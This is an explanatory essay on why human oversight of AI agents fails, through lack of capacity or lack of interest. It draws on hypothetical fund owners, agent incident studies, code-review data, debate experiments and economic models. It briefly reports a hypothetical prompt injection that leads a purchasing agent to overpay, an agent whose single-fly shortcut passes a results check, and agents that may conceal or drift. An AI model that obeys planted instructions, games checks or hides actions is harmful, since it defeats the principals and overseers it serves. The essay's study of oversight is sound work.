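# Lack of interest and lack of capacity as separate causes of failed AI oversight

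## What overseeing an AI agent requires, and the claim that it fails in two ways

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal, with little instruction in between. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, while an agent told to repair a program or run a purchasing desk splits the job into parts, uses other software to carry them out, and delivers a result at the end. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. The agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that has the authority to direct or stop it.

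Oversight means finding out what an agent does, judging it, and correcting or stopping it where needed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively, but people are unreliable in the role. Overseers "may be lacking in competence or be harmfully incentivised", according to the abstract of *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, a journal article on the Act. These are separate causes of failure. An overseer who lacks capacity would miss a problem, or be unable to correct it, even with a strong reason to try. One who lacks interest could feasibly find and correct the problem but has too little reason to do so. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because making the agent's actions easier to see seems to help only an overseer who wants to look.

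### The steps of oversight

For most AI agents, approving every action in advance defeats the purpose of having an agent. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group leader whose agent sorts her correspondence, drafts replies and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She might as well write the letters herself if she has to review every item, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she will miss a confidential detail sent to a journalist.

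Delegation therefore moves the work of verification, which is checking whether what an agent did or produced is right, but doesn't remove it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) divides this work into three stages. Before the agent starts, someone has to set the limits of its authority and decide which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for someone to notice if the agent goes wrong. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and repair any mistakes. The principal depends on records for much of this work.

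Overseeing an AI agent requires five things. A record of what the agent did must exist, and someone must look at it, understand it, judge whether the agent's actions were acceptable, and be able to act on that judgement. Oversight fails if any one of these is missing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which the overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. For example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has missed a haemorrhage on a head scan, judges that the miss endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report. Monitoring succeeds only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer is able to act and a suitable action is feasible. The paper does not list looking as a separate step. It treats poor motivation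 as one of several things that impair detection, along with bad interfaces and too little training, and it counts willingness as part of an overseer's "capability", along with authority and skill. This usage may be harmless when planning a hospital's procedures, but it blurs the distinction between lack of interest and lack of capacity, because it counts an overseer who cannot be bothered as less capable.

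Agents also make the record less dependable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* names two risks. Compression occurs when the principal receives a short result that covers many steps and hides where the decisive action took place, so even a principal who reads everything provided can still miss it. Substitution occurs when the system that acted also writes the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its actions, which leaves the principal with nothing independent to check the account against.

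### Two owners

Suppose Ruth and Martin each own an investment fund, and each tells an AI agent to grow it. Both agents set up companies, arrange loans and supply contracts among them, and back the loans with guarantees, until each fund is at the centre of about forty companies and several hundred contracts. All of this is within the instruction. Each agent files a weekly report that lists every new company and contract with the reason for it, and would truthfully answer any question about them. Both sets of reports include one guarantee that makes the whole group liable if a particular small supplier fails.

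Ruth reads every report, but she has no training in company law or group accounts. She reads the guarantee twice and moves on because it looks to her like all the others. Martin audited corporate groups for twenty years and would spot it within an hour, but his returns are good and he doesn't open the reports. When the supplier fails, both funds collapse.

The instruction, the record, the power to stop the agent and the loss are the same in both cases. Ruth's oversight failed because she did not understand the record, and Martin's failed because he did not look at it. A large reward for finding the dangerous guarantee would have saved Martin's fund but not Ruth's. A plain diagram with the guarantee marked in red would have saved Ruth's fund but not Martin's, because he would have filed it unread.

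Real principals seldom fail in only one of these ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and their users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without any prompt for approval, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not give informed approval. (The categories overlap.) The 31 resemble Ruth's case, but some of the 80 may not be purely Martin's. Users switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session, and the study finds that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Some of these users may have stopped reviewing because they had learned nothing from the prompts.

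Approval alone is weak evidence of either cause. Repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. A user who stops approving individual actions may still be overseeing the agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fully auto-approve about 20 per cent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users auto-approve more often and also interrupt the agent more often, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. An experienced user who auto-approves actions but stays ready to interrupt has changed the method of oversight, whereas Martin has stopped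 overseeing the agent.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what an overseer needs. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world. A working stop button may provide it. A broken one is a "pseudo-option", and someone who holds it can only watch.
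- Epistemic access: the person has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, which includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: the person can decide for any path of action open to them and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to mitigate risks, with due regard to the interests of users and others. Someone may fall short through lack of motivation, through a conflict of interest, or through malice, like a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

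All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Causal power and epistemic access belong under capacity, and fitting intentions under interest. Ruth wants to protect her fund and has full authority over her agent, but she lacks epistemic access. Martin lacks fitting intentions. This mapping needs one adjustment, because Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access by what a person knows, and Martin, who has read nothing, knows no more about the guarantee than Ruth does. If access meant only what he already knows, he would lack it too, and under their formula he would escape responsibility for the guarantee by keeping the folder shut.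 But Martin first has to decide whether to open the reports, and he knows enough to make that decision, since he knows that they exist, that he can read them, and that large sums depend on them. Capacity should therefore include what an overseer could learn with feasible effort, as well as what he knows now.

Failures of self-control are hard to classify as either a lack of interest or a lack of capacity. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. This person can recognise a dangerous vehicle, has the means to stop it and wants to do the job well, so it seems unfair to call the lapse a lack of interest. But it is also an odd kind of incapacity, because a reason to concentrate may work for an hour and fail over a whole shift, and explaining the vehicles' behaviour would not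 help. Sterz and colleagues find the same ambiguity in "learned carelessness", the habit of not checking that grows when a system has run for a long time without trouble. They say it may reflect either poor self-control or intentions that no longer fit the role.

In a workshop described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts twenty minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers need sustained motivation as well as understanding and control, and that the design of their work has been overlooked. Shorter shifts and better jobs reduce this kind of boredom and frustration, but they would not help Ruth or Martin.

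The AI Act addresses some of the four conditions more directly than others. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in this list. They observe that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text, although the Act's penalties give firms a strong incentive to comply. A firm could therefore give Martin everything Article 14 names, and he could still never open a report.

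### The argument

The claim that better tools cannot repair every failure of oversight rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Lack of capacity and lack of interest are distinct causes of failed oversight.
2. Tools that explain what an agent does, or report it, raise capacity only.
3. A principal without interest will not use the added capacity.
4. Therefore lack of interest needs changed incentives, liability or mandated review.

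Liability here means that the principal must pay for harm the agent causes. Mandated review is a check that a law, regulator or contract requires whether or not the principal wants it.

Ruth and Martin show that the causes can occur separately, which is all that (1) requires. They may not usually do so, as the users who gave up on unreadable prompts suggest. At least some writers on remedies already treat the causes separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes one measure to ensure that overseers have the expertise to evaluate what the AI produces, and another to remove incentives to approve by default.

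Work by Sterz and colleagues supports (2). They list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which of the four conditions each one affects. Five are features of the system's technical design, including methods that make the system understandable and its outputs interpretable. They mark none of the five as affecting self-control or fitting intentions. The mapping is conceptual rather than experimental, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

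The weak point is the word "only", and the same problem affects (3). A tool that turns an afternoon's reading into a one-line warning helps people understand, but it also makes checking take less effort, so a principal who would not spend an afternoon on it may spend ten seconds. If "without interest" means that the principal would gain nothing from finding the problem, (3) is nearly true by definition but describes few people. If it means that the gain is small, (3) covers many more people and may well be false of them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formalises the worry with a model in which small differences in the ability to verify lead rational workers to behave in sharply different ways.

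Even if all three premises are granted, they do not fully support (4). They establish that explanation and reporting do not reduce lack of interest, but the claim that incentives, liability or mandated review would remove it needs separate evidence. Sterz and colleagues, for instance, list accountability among their sixteen factors as both helping and hindering fitting intentions. Overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may stop overriding it when they doubt they could explain their decision.

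### Why assume a faithful agent

The agents in the story of the two owners were faithful agents, meaning that each pursued the goal its principal set and hid nothing from a principal who asked. Assuming a faithful agent removes the problem that economists have traditionally treated as central to delegation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) summarises Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account, in which a principal gives some decision authority to an agent whose interests or information differ from the principal's own. The principal then pays for monitoring, the agent pays to give assurances, and some loss remains after both. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) separates the two sources of trouble, conflicting incentives and unequal information. It argues that with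 an AI agent unequal information can cause trouble by itself, because the agent has no inherent values to conflict with the principal's.

Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar view and name three gaps that remain even when the agent has no interests of its own. The principal cannot write down the objective completely, never sees some of the information the agent takes in, and observes the results but not the actions and reasoning behind them. In their hypothetical example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, though it gains nothing from them and conceals nothing.

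If the agent is faithful and the record is complete, the principal can close the last of these gaps by asking. The other two remain, but their effects are on record, with the forty orders in the log and the guarantee in the weekly report. Whether anyone finds them depends on whether the principal asks and understands the answer. If oversight still fails, the cause cannot be deceit by the agent.

Actual agents may fall short of this ideal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when agents delegate to other agents, each may hold information that is hard for the principal to observe, such as its reasoning traces, and may pursue goals that diverge from the principal's. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that AI agents have rival interests that a principal must align through incentives, but they also expect misalignment and behavioural drift. An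 agent that conceals things could defeat oversight even by a principal who is able and eager to look, which would be a different failure from Ruth's or Martin's.

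## Lack of capacity: trying would not be enough

An overseer lacks capacity if, even with a strong reason to look, they would miss the problem or be unable to correct it. Ruth would still miss it because she could not follow her agent's contracts. Martin left his reports unopened, but he would notice the problem if he had a strong reason to read them.

Whether trying would be enough depends on the problem and the deadline. Ruth cannot interpret a guarantee, but she would notice if her agent lost a third of her money. The test covers only what she could do before the harm becomes irreversible. She could qualify as an accountant with five years and a strong enough reason, but the supplier will fail long before then. Capacity also comes in degrees. Hard work might raise her chance of finding the clause from one in ten to one in five, which is still poor.

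### Five kinds of incapacity

The same two funds can illustrate five different obstacles, if the details of the story change a little each time.

- No usable record: the agent reports that it "arranged supply finance for the group" and keeps no copy of the contracts. Even Martin could not find the guarantee in that sentence.
- Opaque reasoning: the contracts are on file, but the agent chose this supplier over four others because of a pattern in thousands of prices that it cannot put into words. Martin can see what the agent did but not whether it chose well.
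- Missing expertise: the record is complete, and an auditor would find it clear, but Ruth is not an auditor.
- Too much volume or speed: Martin needs an hour to check one company's contracts, and the agent sets up forty companies a day.
- No power to intervene: Martin finds the guarantee on Monday, but the agent signed it on Friday and the bank will not release him.

Since Ruth's agent is faithful, she could ask it which contract is dangerous. This would help her a good deal if the agent had recognised the danger, because it would name the guarantee. But the agent may not have recognised it. Or it may reply that the supplier is very unlikely to fail, and Ruth would have to decide whether to believe an honest estimate that could still be wrong and that she cannot check.

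### What a principal could hire

Ruth could not have found the guarantee alone, but she could have paid Martin to find it. A principal with money lacks capacity, in the strict sense, only for what nobody could be hired to do. Expertise is the easiest thing to buy, and extra reviewers can handle volume up to a point. But nobody can be hired to recover a record that the agent never kept or reasons that no one knows how to extract, and the bank may not release a signed guarantee even if offered money.

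This changes the verdict on Ruth, because she might have hired an auditor if she had been offered a reward. She knew that she had no training in company law, and an auditor's fee is small compared with an investment fund. If she could have hired one but saw too little reason to, her fund failed because she lacked interest in getting help. She has a better excuse if she couldn't have known that the work was beyond her, because people don't hire help for a problem they don't suspect. Someone whose agent manages a small pension may be unable to afford an auditor, and is then limited to what they can do alone.

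Adding reviewers does not always help either. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that human reviewers miss mistakes because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to find that type of mistake, and that further review reduces only the first problem. For example, ten reviewers with Ruth's training would all pass the guarantee.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people who expect disaster from delegating to advanced AI need to show why this case would differ so radically from the ones in the economic literature. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, replied that the literature hardly covers principals who understand much less than their agents. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality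 is more limited than the agent's. Models of unequal ability usually make the principal a capable firm and the agent an individual who makes mistakes. Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out Ruth's problem.

A few models drop that assumption. In one, a worker improves short-term results at the expense of the employer's future benefit, and the employer loses because it does not know the worker can do this. Carlier and Davidson think people can learn little from such models because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Hanson disagreed in a comment on the essay, arguing that real principals are unaware of many things and that simple models, such as supply and demand, can still be useful. Another reader objected that the essay does not explain its search method, which matters when the main finding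 is an absence. The count is also from 2020.

### When experts go looking

People whose job is to find mistakes are useful evidence about capacity, because when they struggle, indifference is unlikely to be the reason. Passi and Singh (2026) observed such a team in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. The team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks and works out what went wrong.

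In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method averages each fly's speed, then averages across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of its results. But when the team reconstructed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong answer.

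Other errors are harder to see. A second task required the agent to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air, using data that might pass between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. An agent that overlooks this difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the program runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher can check for larger mistakes in seconds by seeing whether the graph's lines for the left and right legs alternate, as the legs do when a fly walks. Someone who didn't know how a fly walks wouldn't know to look for this.

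Overseers may be unable to use a record even when it is complete. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Asking the system to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading the log, because models' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong. Even a faithful agent may sincerely misdescribe how it reached a decision.

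Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene effectively only if they already know enough about the agent, can observe its work and can control it. They find that builders tend to provide ways to intervene first, since a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their evidence comes from one laboratory, and some of it is encouraging, because the team caught the agent that relied on one fly. Experts who had time to reconstruct the whole run were able to do this, but many principals have neither the expertise nor the time.

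### More work than reviewers can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-authored.

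The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The nature of review also changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
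| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment.

That steady figure of three looks like a limit on attention, and He and colleagues conclude that demand for review outgrew the capacity to supply it. But lack of interest could produce the same pattern. The company's target was a count of merged pull requests, which did not reflect the decline in review. The company set no limit on spending for AI coding tools, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, so it could presumably have paid for more review. Reviewers may have lacked capacity because the company was not interested in providing it. Experiments that vary pay could help separate these explanations, but this study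 only observed a single company.

It is also unclear whether less review did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-authored changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects that take longer to appear. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

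*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in a sample of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to roughly half their early 2024 level. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when the study weights its figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

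*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, finds no support for the idea that AI reviewers eliminate the difficulty of reviewing so much code. The evidence is only correlational, and the interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they are already struggling. But AI review also creates more checking, since 89 per cent of the developers check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid.

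*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general theory around this bottleneck. In this theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and verification becomes the scarce resource that limits how much useful work an economy gets from its agents. The theory also suggests that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because people can check them in seconds.

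The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Competition pushes firms to automate them anyway, because a firm that skips verification keeps the profit while others bear part of the risk. Firms that automate junior work also stop training the people who would have become expert verifiers.

When verification is "too expensive", the cause may be lack of interest rather than lack of capacity. If a firm could run a check but it costs more than the firm would gain, the firm lacks interest, because a strong enough reason would make it pay. The economy as a whole may still lack capacity. Any one fund can hire an auditor of Martin's skill by outbidding the others, but if ten thousand funds want such an auditor and there are only a thousand, nine thousand will go without whatever they offer. Catalini and colleagues derive this scarcity from a model rather than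 measuring it. Their result depends heavily on the assumption that human time will continue to limit verification, though tests and formal proofs already check some code without anyone reading it.

### Borrowing judgement from AI

Scalable oversight is research into using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Ruth might watch one system argue that the guarantee is harmless and another argue that it could ruin the group. She would only have to tell which argument was better, not find the clause herself. The method works if true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones.

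Scalable oversight adds something only if a person with AI help does better than the AI alone. Otherwise the person might as well accept the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation went beyond a single exchange. They suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it requires no skill in judging the model's arguments, and it helps less as models become able to answer the questions that people can.

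Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own. In the first, 192 people answered questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always correct. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, participants researched the model's long answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

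Other experiments support the same conclusion. Recchia and colleagues summarise Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the stronger partner, the pair typically did worse than the AI by itself. Khan and colleagues (2024) had a single AI system argue for an answer that was sometimes wrong. Judges became less accurate as the system became stronger, because they agreed with it more often.

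Debate may help a judge more than a single adviser does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate leads human judges to correct themselves but does not do the same for weaker AI models. If that holds generally, debate extends what a person can judge, but a principal cannot save that person's time by using a weaker model as the judge instead.

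Another approach combines several experts, none of whom could judge the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which record that a particular answer is wrong without identifying the right one. A tax lawyer might be able to rule out one explanation of a fund's losses without knowing the true one. Given enough of these labels, the method estimates how well an AI system performs. Ruth could use it to estimate how often her agent makes mistakes, but not to find out whether this particular guarantee is one of them.

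Most of these experiments ask people to choose between answers to a question. Overseeing several hundred contracts is harder, because someone first has to notice that a contract raises a question. On the other hand, researchers usually design these methods for a model that may be trying to mislead the judge, whereas a faithful agent would point out the weaknesses in its own case. AI help can extend human judgement, but the experiments do not yet show that people can reliably tell when the help is wrong.

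### Oversight that cannot happen as described

Companies and regulators often promise that a human will oversee an AI system without explaining how. Manheim and Homewood argue that in some cases no one could provide that oversight. To step in while a system is running, a person has to understand what it is doing and react before the damage occurs. A car's fuel injection operates too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. People also cannot meaningfully supervise an AI system's changes to a complex program as it makes them, because even the program's developers often do not know what a change will do.

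Reviewing the work afterwards avoids the problem of speed, but the reviewer must still detect the failure and be able to undo it. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but a fund owner may have no way to reverse a guarantee. Review that comes too late to undo a failure should not count as protection against it, though it may prevent the next one.

Manheim and Homewood therefore want anyone who claims to supervise an AI system to document which risks the method addresses, what conditions it depends on and how it could fail. When nothing better exists, they suggest a simple measure, calculated by multiplying the share of cases that someone checks by the share of problems that checking detects and the share of detected problems that someone fixes. Ruth and Martin both score zero, although each could truthfully claim that a human was in charge. Ruth checks every case but detects no problems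 of this kind, while Martin would detect nearly all of them but checks no cases.

Their paper is a conceptual review, so it does not estimate how many real claims of oversight are impossible to fulfil. People can sometimes control a system that they cannot watch. Engineers keep fuel injection safe by programming strict limits in advance, and Martin could forbid his agent to sign any guarantee without his approval. But someone has to know beforehand what to forbid. Ruth saw nothing unusual in the guarantee when she read it, so she could not have written that rule without help.

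## Lack of interest: looking does not repay the effort

Nothing prevented Martin from spending the hour it would have taken to find the guarantee, but he had too little reason to. How much reason an overseer has depends on their stake, which is what they personally gain, or avoid losing, when a problem comes to light. A reviewer on a fixed salary may have no stake. Others have a negative stake because knowing would leave them worse off, and they may make an effort to stay ignorant. An indifferent overseer leaves the record unread simply because reading it would take more effort than they expect it to be worth to them.

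### The price of attention

Suppose Martin's fund is worth $10 million, the weekly report takes an hour to read, and he values an hour at $200. Reading every report costs him about $10,000 a year. Even if reading them were certain to prevent a collapse, it would be worth the cost only if he thought the chance of a collapse that year was above one in a thousand. After several good years, he might sincerely believe the chance is lower.

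Economists call it rational inattention when people leave information unexamined because the expected gain from looking doesn't justify the effort. The mathematical theory goes back to *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), which models people whose actions can respond to what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Capacity here is the measure engineers use for how much information a telephone line can carry each second. This limit makes people in the model behave much as if they saw the world unclearly, or faced a penalty each time they changed course.

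A person with limited attention has to neglect something, which is a kind of incapacity, but they choose what to neglect. Stevens (2022), in lecture slides on the theory, explains that information is abundant but hard to gather and absorb, and that people decide how much to acquire in response to incentives. Someone who owns ten businesses cannot follow all ten closely, whatever the reward, but they could follow any one of them. If they ignore the one an AI agent runs, the cause is lack of interest, because a larger stake in that business would draw their attention away from the other nine.

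The choice can be rational even when the beliefs behind it are wrong. If Martin thinks the chance of a collapse is one in ten thousand when it is really one in ten, he will have what seems to him a good reason not to open the reports, which are the main evidence that could correct him. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this kind of error among workers. In its model, workers' misjudgement of what an AI system can do affects their effort, which determines whether a better system improves their joint work.

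### One overseer among many

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs explained why voters have little reason to study candidates' policies, even when a great deal is at stake. Each voter has to do all the work of studying them, but a single vote almost never decides an election, so the voter gets almost nothing back. Economists call this rational ignorance, because staying uninformed makes sense for each voter even though it is bad for the electorate.

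Martin is not in this position, because he can stop his agent by himself. But suppose 2,000 small investors own the fund, each with $5,000 in it. One of them could spend an hour on the decisive report and write to the managers, who might have a one in fifty chance of acting on her letter. Even if she knew the fund would otherwise collapse, the letter would be worth only $100 to her, half the value of the hour if she values her time as Martin does. The same letter would be worth $200,000 to the investors as a group.

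Free-riding can stop people from looking even when each has the power to act alone. Suppose a few partners own the fund, and any one of them can cancel a contract. A check costs the partner who makes it $1,000 and saves every partner $5,000. A sole owner would make the check, but a partner would rather let someone else do it and save the $5,000 without paying the $1,000.

If the partners cannot agree whose job it is, each has to guess what the others will do. A partner who checks is certain to get $4,000. One who leaves it to the others gets $5,000, unless nobody checks. The two choices are equally good when there is a one in five chance that none of the others will check, so the partners end up neglecting the job just often enough to make this true. With two partners, each neglects it 20 per cent of the time, and nobody checks 4 per cent of the time. With five partners, nobody checks about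 13 per cent of the time, and with twenty, about 18 per cent.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and it means that adding overseers can make it more likely that nobody looks. The partners can avoid the problem by making one of them responsible. Requiring them all to agree before anyone may intervene makes it worse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) mentions this obstacle, along with the weaker incentive of an owner who receives only part of the benefit.

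### When the harm falls on outsiders

The investors and partners would all gain from a check that none of them makes. Sometimes, however, the people who would gain from a check have no say in whether it happens. Suppose Martin's agent learns that small suppliers will tolerate payment after 120 days instead of 30, and it delays paying every bill. The fund grows, as Martin asked, and the agent lists each delay in its report. Some suppliers run out of cash and lay off their staff.

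Suppose the delays cost the suppliers and their workers $400,000, while the fund eventually pays $10,000 to settle a complaint. A $20,000 audit would have caught the problem in time. The audit would have saved everyone together far more than it cost, but Martin would have spent $20,000 to save $10,000. In Catalini and colleagues' theory, firms that skip verification make the same calculation.

Martin may have more than money at stake. If he cares about the suppliers or fears for his reputation, some of their loss becomes his own and he has more reason to look. Without such motives, he has no reason to look even if he correctly estimates every risk, including the harm to the suppliers.

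### What a faithful agent leaves to find

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent that serves its principal well can weaken the principal's reason to supervise it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have formal authority over a company while its executives have real authority, because a board that knows little does best to approve the executives' proposals. If it overruled them, it might choose something worse.

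In the model, a principal chooses how much effort to put into learning about possible projects. Her favourite project would earn her a profit of *B*. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, she expects a share α of that profit, where α measures how closely their aims agree and equals 1 when they agree completely. The agent has a chance *e* of finding out which projects are good. A principal who learns nothing and approves whatever the agent proposes therefore expects α*eB*, while one who is fully informed gets *B*. What she gains from being informed is the difference:

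(1 − α*e*)*B*

The principal keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. Aghion and Tirole write this condition as (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *E* is her chance of becoming informed and *g*′(*E*) is the burden of raising that chance slightly.

Suppose *B* is $100,000. If the agent shares half of her aims and finds a good project 80% of the time, she can gain $60,000 from being informed. If it shares all of her aims, she can gain $20,000. If it also finds a good project 98% of the time, she can gain $2,000. Even a faithful agent therefore leaves her a reason to look unless it is also competent.

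In Aghion and Tirole's model, which is about people, a principal benefits from not interfering because subordinates show more initiative when they expect their proposals to survive. An AI agent presumably does not try less hard when its principal might overrule it, so she loses less by checking its work. But she may also gain less. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with others in which everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and checking makes people behave better. A faithful agent is not tempted to embezzle, so checking deters nothing and can at most catch the agent's honest mistakes and gaps in the principal's instructions.

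The quantity *B* includes only the principal's own profit. Aghion and Tirole observe that head offices tend to keep control of decisions that affect the whole firm, because a division manager's preferred choice may be bad for other divisions. The firm bears those effects, so they lower α, but effects on people outside the firm do not. An agent with an α of 1 does what suits its principal, which may harm everyone else.

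In the example where the principal can gain only $2,000 by checking the agent, suppose that one in fifty of the agent's projects does $1 million of damage to outsiders, an expected $20,000 per project. If a proper check costs $5,000, the principal will not pay for it, although the outsiders would if they could. With a less loyal agent, she would have investigated to protect herself and might have found the damage along the way, though she might not have acted on it if it cost her nothing. The agent's obedience removes this accidental protection for outsiders without reducing the damage.

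Real agents are unlikely to reach an α of 1, because principals cannot write down everything they want. Martin's agent followed its instruction and still signed a guarantee he would never have wanted, so he had a lot to gain from being informed. But principals act on how closely they believe the agent agrees with them, and a long run of good returns makes that agreement look close to perfect.

### Paying a reviewer to stay alert

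A principal who wants to check an agent may hire a reviewer. The reviewer's interest in checking then depends on the contract, and as Huang and colleagues note, an institution may judge its workers by standards that do not match the effort verification takes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this mismatch grows as AI systems improve.

Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on insurance claims. A reviewer who reads a draft properly catches any error in it, but reading it takes $1 worth of effort. An error that gets through costs the firm $500. The firm cannot see whether the reviewer reads the drafts, but it later learns whether each decision was right, so it pays the reviewer a bonus for every right decision.

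A reviewer who approves everything without reading it still earns the bonus whenever the AI system is right. If the system errs 10 per cent of the time, reading raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to justify $1 of effort. As errors become rarer, the bonus must be larger.

| AI error rate | What reading saves the firm, per decision | Reviewer's effort, per decision | Bonus needed for each right decision |
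|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $1 | $10 |
| 1% | $5 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $1 | $1,000 |

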